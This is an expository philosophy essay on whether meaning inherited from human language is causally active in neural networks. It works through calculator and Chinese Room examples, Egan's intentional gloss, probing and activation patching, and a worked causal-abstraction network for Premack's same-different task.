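# Causal role and inherited content in neural networks

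## What it means for content to be inherited, and for it to be active

A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. A map stands for a city, and many cognitive scientists hold that some patterns of brain activity stand for the objects a person sees. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, use the same word for patterns of numbers that form inside a network while it runs. They may report that one pattern represents the language of a text and another represents whether a sentence is true. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that this usage is helpful in engineering, but point out that philosophers have long wanted more from a representation than a correlation with some feature of the world. Philosophers also want it to play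 the right role in the system, and they want something to determine what it is about.

It is hard to say what gives a state its content in a network trained on human writing, because the words in the training text already had meanings. If a state inside a language model is about Paris, perhaps that is only because people use the word "Paris" for a city. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that language models arguably inherit the meanings of natural language. Even if they do, a network works by multiplying and adding numbers, and it isn't obvious that a meaning inherited from speakers plays any part in those calculations.

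### The pocket calculator

A simpler machine raises the same puzzle. Press 2, +, 3 and = on a pocket calculator and the display shows a 5. There are no numbers inside the case, only voltages, and the designers wired the circuit so that those key presses end in a lit 5. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, describes such a device with two functions. One of them, g, takes sequences of key presses to states of the display. The machine literally satisfies g, because key presses and displays are physical events. The other function is addition, which takes pairs of numbers to numbers, and no physical device can satisfy that one directly. An interpretation I connects the two by assigning numbers to the key presses and to the displays. The device adds when

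g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

The keys must cause the display to show something that stands for the sum of the numbers the keys stand for. Cummins compares this arrangement to London's Tower Bridge, with physical causes along the lower span, arithmetic along the upper span, and the interpretation connecting them.

The states along the lower span are vehicles. A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content, here a voltage or a lit numeral. Its content is what it represents, which determines what would make it correct or incorrect. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, adds that when a representation takes part in a causal process, it does so in virtue of its vehicle. For example, the voltage that represents the number five, rather than the number itself, changes other voltages.

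Three questions about this machine are easy to confuse: what a state represents, what sets the standard by which it is right or wrong, and what makes its content matter to the machine's behaviour.

Cummins uses mislabelled buttons to argue that a calculator's states have a meaning in the system that is separate from their conventional meaning, since otherwise it would make no sense to call the labels wrong. Suppose an assembly worker swaps the caps on the 2 and 7 keys. A customer who presses the key marked 7, then + and 3 and =, sees a 5 and thinks the machine is broken, but it has added correctly if the key marked 7 stands for two. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but the equation doesn't settle which numbers the numerals stand for, because for addition alone it holds just as well if every numeral stands for twice its usual value.

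Whether the calculator made a mistake depends on whether we judge it by the customer's expectations or by its circuit diagram. The semantic standard is whatever determines when a state counts as correct and when it counts as an error. An example in Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) shows that this standard can lie well outside the machine. An American drinks machine enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and everyone calls that a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, size and metal as the American quarter, its mechanism and state Q stay the same, but the Panamanian coin is now the right one and an American quarter counts as a slug. The only relevant change is in what the machine's owners and users want it to detect.

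State Q has inherited content, which philosophers also call derived content, meaning that its semantic standard comes from something that already has content, in this case people's intentions. Original content does not depend on the content of anything else, and the usual candidate for it is human thought. People use the sign "%" to mean percent by a collective arrangement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, but it seems that they could think about percentages before they had one. Dennett and Haugeland, however, find it most promising to deny that even mental representations have original content.

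The word "inherited" has a second use in this literature. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, applies it to representations that a person must translate into the brain's own representations to understand, as a reader does with print. He says that representations in the brain that need no translation have autonomous meaning. This distinction is about understanding, and placing a state on one side of it need not settle where the state's standard of correctness comes from.

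The causal role of a state is the pattern of its causes and effects within a system. A property of the state is causally relevant to an effect if changing that property, with other things held fixed, would change the effect. When someone presses the 5 key on a calculator, the display depends on which contact the key closes, but not on the key's colour. The meaning of the numeral is harder to classify. If everybody agreed tonight to use "5" for the number six, the calculator would light up the same segments tomorrow, although its answer to 2 + 3 would be wrong by the new convention. So the convention seems causally irrelevant to the display. But the engineers chose the wiring because of what the numerals meant to their customers, and under another convention they would have built a different circuit.

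Content is active if it is causally relevant to what the system does. Human minds seem to supply clear cases. Block observes that a brain that grasps the meaning of an obscure word can win its owner a quiz show, and he thinks a theory of meaning should explain how a relation between a brain and something as abstract as a meaning could have such effects. The definitions allow inherited content to be active and original content to be idle. Whether content is inherited depends on where its standard comes from, and it takes an argument to infer from that what difference the content makes, or the reverse.

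### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

On most accounts, a state that carries information and is used by the system still doesn't count as a representation unless it could misrepresent. Measles spots mean measles, but if it turns out that the patient never had measles, then the spots did not mean measles after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this natural meaning and notes that it cannot be false. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, and most philosophers want representations to be like the sentence. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's reason, which is roughly that a system that gets something right means something by it only if it could also have got it wrong.

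This requirement rules out the simplest theory of content, that a state represents whatever causes it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, imagines a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb, both of which cause the same state in an observer. Intuitively, the observer is mistaken about the white wall, but the simple theory implies that the state means "red, or white under a red bulb" and so is correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". It also arises in networks. Suppose a unit in an image classifier becomes active for dogs and occasionally for foxes. A complete record of when the unit is active would be consistent with its being either a dog detector that sometimes errs or a dog-or-fox detector that never does.

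Not everyone agrees. The linguist Noam Chomsky would drop talk of misrepresentation and error from the science of the mind and use "representation" as a label for internal structures, without committing to anything that they represent. Egan replies that intelligent systems have many kinds of mediating states, and surely not all of them are representations. This is a strong objection in the case of neural networks, which produce an enormous number of intermediate values for every word they process.

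### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

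The vector at each token's position then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something and adds the result, so that if h is the vector on the way in, the vector on the way out is

h + a + m,

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from a small feed-forward network that takes h + a as its input. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Anything that an early layer writes into it remains available to later layers, unless some layer in between cancels it.

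Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix vectors computed from those positions. The head adds this mixture to the residual stream at the current position. Something the model computed at the word "France" can therefore affect its next-token prediction several words later. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

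Unlike the calculator, a head that copies a vector from one place to another might be only a router, a component that selects or moves a state but whose own task doesn't depend on what the state represents. A consumer, by contrast, is a component whose success at its task depends on whether the state it responds to is correct. Martínez's example of a case with no consumer is tree rings. An onlooker can learn the tree's age from them, but nothing in the tree uses that information.

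Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount that early work on image classifiers suggested the vehicles were single units, each for an attribute such as red or vertical edge. This view came into doubt for larger networks, and many researchers now suspect that the vehicles are directions in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the activation vector h. If v is a vector of length one, the dot product h · v measures how far h extends in the direction of v, and adding a positive multiple of v to h pushes it further that way. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network could encode more features than it has units. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "feature" both for the vehicle, a direction inside the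 network, and for the content, something outside it such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers can study such states by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. A researcher runs sentences labelled true or false through the network, records the activation vector h at some layer, and fits a vector w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or at least about something correlated with truth in those sentences.

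It doesn't follow that the model uses the information. Suppose the calculator contains a stray wire that is live whenever the first number is odd, but that leads nowhere. A probe on that wire would detect odd numbers perfectly, yet cutting the wire would change none of the sums, because the calculator doesn't use it. The problem is worse in larger models. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that, as models grow, so does the number of possible spurious correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for.

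This point has already changed research practice. Williams and colleagues describe how Azaria and Mitchell used a model's activations to decode whether statements were true, and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised badly. They also argued that an internal state is a belief only if it drives behaviour that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the states as well as decoding them.

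An interchange intervention, or activation patching, replaces an internal state with the value it takes on another input. On the calculator, we could enter 7 + 3 and record the voltages that store the first number, then enter 2 + 3 and overwrite the stored first number with the recorded voltages before the circuit adds. If the display shows 10 instead of 5, the adding circuit depends on that state in the way we would expect if the state stood for the first number. The same swap on the stray wire would not change the display.

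With a language model the two inputs might be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher copies the vector at the country's name, at one layer, from the run on Italy into the run on France, and checks whether the prediction moves from Paris to Rome. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the model's answer depends on the country. The method has limits of its own. A swap of the whole vector brings along everything else that the vector carries, so researchers often swap only its component along one direction. And however fine the swap, what the experimenter changes is a vehicle. A shift from Paris to Rome is good evidence that the state has a causal role that fits the content "France". Whether being about France made any difference, beyond the difference the numbers made, is something that philosophers answer in at least four ways:

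- Only the physical states act, and their content is at most a description that people find useful for what those states do.
- Internal states take their content from their causal role, so that what a state means depends on how it connects inputs, other states and outputs.
- Training sets the standard of correctness, because it kept certain states for what they did, and a state is in error when it fails to do that.
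- Speakers and users set the standard, so that a state in a language model is about Paris because of how people use the word, much as the drinks machine detects quarters because of what its owners want.

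## The view that only the physical states act

On the view that inherited content is causally idle, activations cause other activations, and what people take them to mean makes no difference to the result. The main support for this view comes from cases where a change of convention leaves the output the same. The calculator would display the same symbols if their meanings changed overnight. Similarly, if everyone swapped the meanings of "Paris" and "Rome", a language model with the same weights would still complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although the sentence would now be false.

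In a well-known example from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske describes a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a high note. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound, and it would have broken even if the words had meant something else or nothing. Dretske did not think that all content is causally irrelevant in this way. As Egan notes, he wanted a theory of representation to explain how content "gets its hands on the steering wheel".

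The meaning of the soprano's words is irrelevant to the breaking of the glass, but a listener who understands the words may cry because of what they mean. So to claim that a network's content plays no causal role is to claim that every step inside the network is like the breaking of the glass rather than the crying.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and words intentionality. John Searle holds that words have only derived intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grounds it in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. Derived and intrinsic intentionality correspond closely to inherited and original content. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) applies the same idea to computers, though without the word "derived". He argues that any intentionality computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people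 who program and use them. On his account, we say that an automatic door knows when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

In the paper's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in, and he recognises characters only by their shapes. The people outside call what they hand in "a story" and "questions", and what he hands back "answers". With good enough rules, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

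The distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality concerns where a meaning comes from. The Chinese Room adds that a process can produce all the right answers without any step that responds to meaning. If the same characters had recorded chess moves instead of a story, the man would have done the same things with them.

One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised rules make up a second system inside the same head. Searle objects that this second system knows only which squiggle follows which. Each side seems to be assuming its own conclusion. But the case for idle content doesn't depend on who is right, because even if the whole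 system understands Chinese, the man still picks out every character by its shape.

In another reply, the computer sits inside a robot, takes input from a camera and controls the robot's arms and legs. Searle says that the man could do this job too, without knowing that some of his symbols came from a camera or that others moved an arm. If he is right, training a language model on images as well as text gives it more numbers to process but doesn't add any step that responds to what the numbers are about.

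In Searle's story, meaning still has the role it had for the calculator's engineers, because whoever wrote the rules would have written different ones if the characters had meant something else. Training on human text could conceivably give meaning a similar role in a network.

It is also unclear how Searle's own account would make human thoughts active. He holds that the biology of brains gives them the causal powers to produce intentionality. This would explain what causes a thought to have content, but not how the content then causes anything.

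### The formality condition

Jerry Fodor stated the point about shapes as a general principle, the formality condition. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), he combined two doctrines. One is that having a belief or a desire means standing in a relation to a mental representation. The other is that mental processes are computations and therefore, in the abstract's words, "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of those representations.

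A machine under this restriction can still make valid inferences. Given a sentence of the form "P and Q", it can find the word "and" and copy out whatever stands before it. If the original sentence was true, the copied one is true as well, although the machine used only the shape of a word. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) describes how results of this kind made the computer model of the mind attractive. Within certain limits, relations of form between sentences can mirror relations of meaning between the propositions they express, so it seems that a machine can get the meaning right by following rules about form alone.

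In a transformer, the formal properties are numerical values. An attention head would compute the same scores from the same numbers whatever those numbers represented.

Fodor thought that psychological laws are stated in terms of content and that computational mechanisms implement them. He compared them to the rough law that tall parents have tall children, which is true even though a description of how the underlying genes work doesn't mention tallness. Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, asks whether laws about content are compatible with the formality condition. To reconcile them, Fodor required that, where content helps to explain behaviour, states that differ in content must also differ in form. Inherited content doesn't meet this requirement, because the swap of "Paris" and "Rome" changes what the model's states are about without changing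 their form.

Searle later argued that form, like meaning, depends on an observer. In his 1990 paper, he claims that nothing is a 0 or a 1 in itself, only because somebody treats it as one. On the standard definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He accepts that a definition requiring the right causal relations among the states could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks syntax would still depend on an observer. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) contains replies to this claim about syntax, which is separate from his earlier claim about meaning.

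An activation of 0.7 is already an interpretation of voltages on a chip, which is a problem for the view that only the physical states of a network act. Defenders of this view could say that activations don't act either, only voltages, but they would then have to give up ordinary explanations of networks in terms of activations as well as explanations in terms of content. It seems better to count numerical values as causally relevant, since engineers can change an activation and see the output change.

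### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, these ideas make the following argument:

1. Each step of a network's computation depends only on the formal properties of its states and weights, which are their numerical values.
2. The network's states have only inherited content, because speakers, designers or users set the standard by which a state is correct.
3. That standard could change while every formal property of the network stayed the same.
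4. A property is causally relevant to an effect only if changing it, with other things held fixed, would change the effect.
5. Therefore, what the network's states represent is causally irrelevant to what the network does.

"What the network does" must mean something like producing one token rather than another. If it meant giving a true answer, the conclusion would be false, because changing the standard can make a true answer false.

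The first premise is hard to deny for any program. The second is the most open to challenge, since theories that base content on causal role or training history imply that a network's states can have content that speakers and users did not give them. The third is plausible for an overnight change of convention. It is less plausible if people had always used the words differently, because the training text, and so the weights, would have been different. Interventionists about causation dispute what the fourth premise should hold fixed.

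### Egan's intentional gloss

Egan reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how cognitive scientists explain things. Her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision from 1982. Marr described a filter that takes in the light intensity I at each point of the image on the retina and computes

∇²G ∗ I.

G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function that blurs the image. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. The asterisk stands for convolution, which applies the combined filter at every point. Where the result changes sign, the light intensity changes sharply, often at the edge of an object.

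Egan identifies the mechanism by this mathematical description. The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an auditory system, or if light behaved differently. She therefore separates mathematical content from cognitive content. The mathematical content of the filter's inputs and outputs consists of the function's arguments and values. The cognitive content consists of things like edges, which theorists mention to explain how an animal sees.

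What she calls the theory proper contains the function, the algorithm and the structures that carry it out. It also contains general facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in intensity at several scales usually coincide with a physical boundary. She thinks this is enough to explain how the filter helps an animal see. Cognitive content belongs to an intentional gloss, which shows readers that the mathematics answers the question they started with.

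Egan illustrates this with an imaginary mechanism called Visua, which computes depth. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact physical copy vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there to see. A textbook author writing for both planets has to replace "edge" with "edgedow", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Readers find the new edition much harder to use. The mechanism is the same in both editions, so Egan concludes that the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depended on what the readers wanted to know.

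Calling something an error is also part of the gloss. When Visua responds to a shadow in poor light as it would to an edge, it computes the same function as always. We call the result a mistake because the animal has failed to see what is there.

Egan does keep mathematical content in the theory proper, and she thinks we need the gloss to see that a theory of vision has explained vision. Her view is also primarily about explanation, whereas the numbered argument is about causes. Still, if the mathematics and the facts about the environment already explain everything a mechanism does, cognitive content seems to have no causal role left.

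Applied to a language model, Egan's view would put the vectors and the operations on them in the theory proper, and "this direction represents France" in the gloss. But the comparison with Marr's filter is imperfect. Egan says that a mathematical description deepens our understanding because we already understand functions such as smoothing and subtraction. In a model of reaching that she discusses, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's, which is the same calculation a sailor uses to plot a course to buried treasure. Nobody already understands a function with billions of parameters in this way. The complete formula would predict every token, but without talk of countries and capitals we might not understand why the model answers as it does. This makes it harder to treat the gloss as optional, though it doesn't refute Egan, who could say that the gloss is just more useful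 here.

### A reply from the study of face cells

Some philosophers think neuroscience already contains explanations that need content. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a reply to Egan in *Philosophy of Science*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts her two conditions for including content in the theory proper. First, scientists must use content to tell one state from another, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. Second, a natural relation, rather than the theorist's convenience, must determine the content. Egan thinks cognitive content meets neither condition, but Heemskerk argues that it meets both in a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao.

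Chang and Tsao marked landmarks on photographs of 200 faces and worked out which combinations of features varied most. They kept 25 dimensions for shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for appearance, such as the texture of the skin, so each face became a list x of 50 numbers. They found that a face cell's response depends on the dot product x · w, where w lists how strongly the cell responds to each dimension. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both types compute the same function, a dot product, and that Chang and Tsao tell them apart by what they represent.

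The obvious objection is that the two types compute different functions, because they have different values of w. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines those values, and that we can explain face recognition only if we know which features of a face they correspond to. This reply seems only partly successful, because two dot products with different weights are different functions, and Egan's theory proper can already include facts about which cells vary with which features.

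Heemskerk has a better argument against relying on such facts alone. Faces usually appear with hands, so a state that varies with faces will also vary with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face. To exclude them, he restricts content to what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. Anything a researcher can extract from a cell but the rest of the brain can't doesn't count as content. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct faces from the activity of about 200 cells. As Heemskerk acknowledges, it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the cells in the same way.

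He also imagines that the cells come to carry information about a sound instead of a shape. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them by a different method, and in both cases the system has changed. But here the cells' weights change along with their content. The numbered argument is about content that changes while the weights stay the same, so the example doesn't affect the third premise.

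Heemskerk argues that some content doesn't come from anyone's interpretation. If he is right, and if something similar holds in artificial networks, the second premise is false of some of their states. But he has not shown that inherited content causes anything. By his standards, even saying that these cells represent faces is a gloss, because Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a precise technical definition but used "face" in its everyday sense. A researcher who says that a direction in a language model represents France would presumably have to define that content just as precisely and show that later layers can decode it.

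### Does derived content have to be idle?

The distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality has returned in discussions of language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares them to a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, whereas someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer because training teaches them statistical regularities in text without giving them access to what the text is about. Keshet thinks this is also true of models that process images, because they often neglect the image and rely on associations between words.

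That evidence shows that some models use images poorly, which does not establish that no model could have intrinsic intentionality. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete, because it covers only learning to predict the next token of human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own outputs.

Keshet concludes that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, on the further ground that they cannot regard their actions as their own. The claim that their content is idle is separate, and it doesn't follow from derived intentionality alone. A shopping list has derived content if anything does, and a shopper who reads "milk" on it comes home with milk. A defender of idle content can answer that only the ink and the shopper's thoughts had any effect. This is hard to test by changing the meaning of "milk" and holding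 everything else fixed, because the word's meaning depends partly on how people like the shopper use it. A language model with fixed weights is different, because people could change what a word means without changing the model.

The argument may also apply to original content. Fodor meant the formality condition to apply to human minds. In Egan's example, Visua and its twin are physically identical but track different things, although no speaker or user has assigned a meaning to their states. If the content of a human thought also depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, it could differ while the brain stayed the same, and the third and fourth premises would then imply that it is idle too. So the fact that a network's content is derived isn't enough reason to think that it is idle while the content of human thoughts is active.

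## The view that internal states take their content from their causal role

The argument for idle content relies on the premise that speakers, designers or users set the standard for every state in a network. This is plausible for a language model's input and output words, but less obvious for the layers in between, where nobody assigned a meaning to any activation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have content. On their account, an intermediate state gets its content from its causal role, that is, from how it depends on the inputs and how the outputs depend on it.

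Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face, the answer is "no". Psychologists use the task to test for abstract thought because it asks about a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, pigeons have not, and two-year-old children succeed only with the help of explicit symbols.

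Suppose a three-year-old gets the answer right by checking whether the shapes match, checking whether the faces match, and comparing the two results. Some state of her brain would then mean roughly "those two faces have the same expression". On the causal-role view, the state means this whether or not anyone interprets it, because matching faces put her brain into that state and her answer depends on the state in the way that the right answer depends on whether the faces match.

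This content is still inherited, since the state's standard of correctness depends on the content of the inputs and outputs. But the state inherits it from other states of the same system, and the causal structure determines what it inherits.

### Cummins, Dennett and Block

The idea is older than modern neural networks. Cummins argued in 1975 that a component's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the larger system. Dennett made a similar claim about content in 1978, writing that the content of an information-bearing state "must be a function of its function in the system". Block's 1986 paper belongs to the tradition of conceptual role semantics, which suggests that a state's content may consist entirely of its role.

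Geiger, Harding and Icard don't commit to that stronger claim, and a pocket calculator illustrates a good reason not to. The fact that it adds doesn't rule out a reading on which every numeral stands for twice its usual value. Once we settle what the keys and the display stand for, though, the doubled reading is no longer appealing for the voltages in between. A voltage that the 2 key causes, and that raises the displayed sum by two, most naturally stands for two.

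### Harding's three criteria

A theory of this kind needs a test for whether an internal state represents anything at all. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, introduces one with a hypothetical example. In it, researchers have trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would be for BERT's activations to represent a word as a verb.

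Harding divides a network at some layer into two parts. The upstream part turns each input s into a vector of activations, h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The pattern of activations over those inputs represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about Z.
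- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent Z on some input.

The calculator's stray wire meets the first criterion but not the second. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first.

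Harding proposes testing for use with an intervention called "ablate", which removes the information about Z and leaves the activation vector otherwise unchanged. If BERT gets much worse at judging grammar without information about parts of speech, it was using that information. A second intervention, "correct", tests for misrepresentation by making the activations carry the right label. If BERT accepts the sentence once its activations mark "waltzes" as a noun, we have good reason to think a misrepresentation caused the original mistake.

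Both tests are hard to do well. The downstream part may use the property in a different form from the one the probe detects, so removing what the probe detects could leave the usable information in place. Removing too much could damage the model in ways unrelated to parts of speech.

For Harding, a representation is incorrect if the downstream part, responding to it in the usual way, processes the input as though the input had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse. Whether the state is in error therefore depends on the behaviour it produces, and whether that behaviour is an error depends on the task, which Harding stipulates. Harding does not intend the three criteria as a complete definition of representation, because theories of content disagree about details such as whether a state misrepresents when the mechanism works properly but the environment has changed.

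### Matching a network to a simpler model

Harding's criteria apply to a state that someone has already picked out. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to decide which parts of a network to treat as states. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system when corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

The simple model for Premack's task is a circuit of "same" gates. A same gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for the two shapes, and A₃ and A₄ for the two faces. The circuit computes

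B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)

C = same(B₁, B₂).

B₁ records whether the shapes match, B₂ records whether the faces match, and C gives the answer, with 1 for "yes". For a network to implement this circuit, the two must satisfy the equation

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level model (here, the neural network), and H is the high-level model (here, the circuit). The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, such as fixing certain units at certain values. Presenting an input also counts as an intervention, because it fixes the values of the input units. L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run(L_i) is the list of values that all its units take when it runs.

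The other two symbols are translations. τ maps a list of values in the network to values of the circuit's variables. ω maps an intervention on the network to an intervention on the circuit, so H_ω(i) is the circuit after the matching change. The equation means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention, apply it to the circuit and run that. This must hold for every intervention that ω covers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the mathematics, calls two models that meet this condition "consistent descriptions of the same causal situation".

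This requires more than Cummins's equation for the calculator, which related only key presses to displays. A lookup table with the right answer for every possible input would satisfy that kind of equation. But it would have no state corresponding to B₂, so there would be nothing we could change to see what would happen if the faces had matched.

### A network that compares shapes and faces

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that implements the circuit. It has thirteen units: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. If x is the list of inputs, the network computes

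h₁ = ReLU(xW₁), h₂ = ReLU(h₁W₂), y = ReLU(h₂W₃).

ReLU replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others alone. The weights are:

```
W₁ =   1  −1   0   0      W₂ =   1  −1   1   0      W₃ =   1
      −1   1   0   0             1  −1   1   0             1
       0   0   1  −1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
       0   0  −1   1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
```

At least one text version of the paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs. With positive weights, the network would give the wrong answer whenever neither pair matched.

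The first two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the shapes match, and if they don't, one of the two is 1. The other two units in that layer do the same for the faces. Let a be the sum of the two shape units and b the sum of the two face units, so that each is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The second hidden layer then contains ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

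y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". If exactly one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither pair matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0.

Let 1 stand for a diamond or a smile, and 0 for a circle or a frown. Four of the sixteen possible inputs show everything the network does:

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
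|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), both pairs match | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), only the shapes match | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 1), only the faces match | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |

We translate the network into the circuit by letting the first pair of hidden units correspond to B₁ and the next pair to B₂. B₁ and B₂ are each 1 if their two units are equal and 0 if they are not. C is 1 if the output is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer, because an abstraction can leave out details.

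### Swapping the state for the faces

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 1, 1), two diamonds and two smiling faces. The network correctly answers "yes". The source input is (1, 0, 1, 0), a diamond and a circle with a smiling and a frowning face, for which the answer is also "yes". In the source run, the hidden pair for the faces is (1, 0). An interchange intervention replaces the base run's pair, (0, 0), with this one and leaves the rest of that layer unchanged.

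The first hidden layer is now (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying by W₂ gives (−1, 1, 0, 1), and ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is "no".

The circuit predicts this "no", because the corresponding intervention sets B₂ to 0 while B₁ stays at 1, and same(1, 0) is 0. The "no" comes from combining matching shapes in one run with mismatched faces in the other. The swap can't have carried it over from the source run, because that run ended in "yes".

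The hidden pair for the faces meets Harding's first two criteria. It carries information about the faces, because its two units are equal exactly when the expressions are. The network uses this information, because replacing the pair changes the answer as the circuit predicts. After the swap, the pair also misrepresents the faces. Both faces in the input are still smiling, but the later layers process the input as though the expressions differed, so the network gives the wrong answer.

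The match with the circuit is limited because the translation covers only values that the units take on some input. For example, no input gives the hidden pair the value (1, 1). If an experimenter forced the pair for the faces to (1, 1) while the shapes matched, b would be 2 and the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "no". But the two units are equal, so under the rule for B₂ the faces would count as matching and the output should be "yes". In this account, a state's causal role is its role over the normal range of its values, so an intervention outside this range provides little evidence about the state's content.

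### Errors that no experimenter caused

One might object that the experimenter causes this error, since the network gets all sixteen inputs right when left alone and so never misrepresents anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore also consider a network that the circuit describes almost perfectly.

Changing the last entry of W₁ from 1 to 0 makes the fourth hidden unit always 0, so a frowning face followed by a smiling one produces the pair (0, 0), just as two matching faces do. The altered network answers "yes" when shown two diamonds with these faces, but the answer should be "no". It is natural to say that the network gets the answer wrong because it misrepresents the faces as having the same expression.

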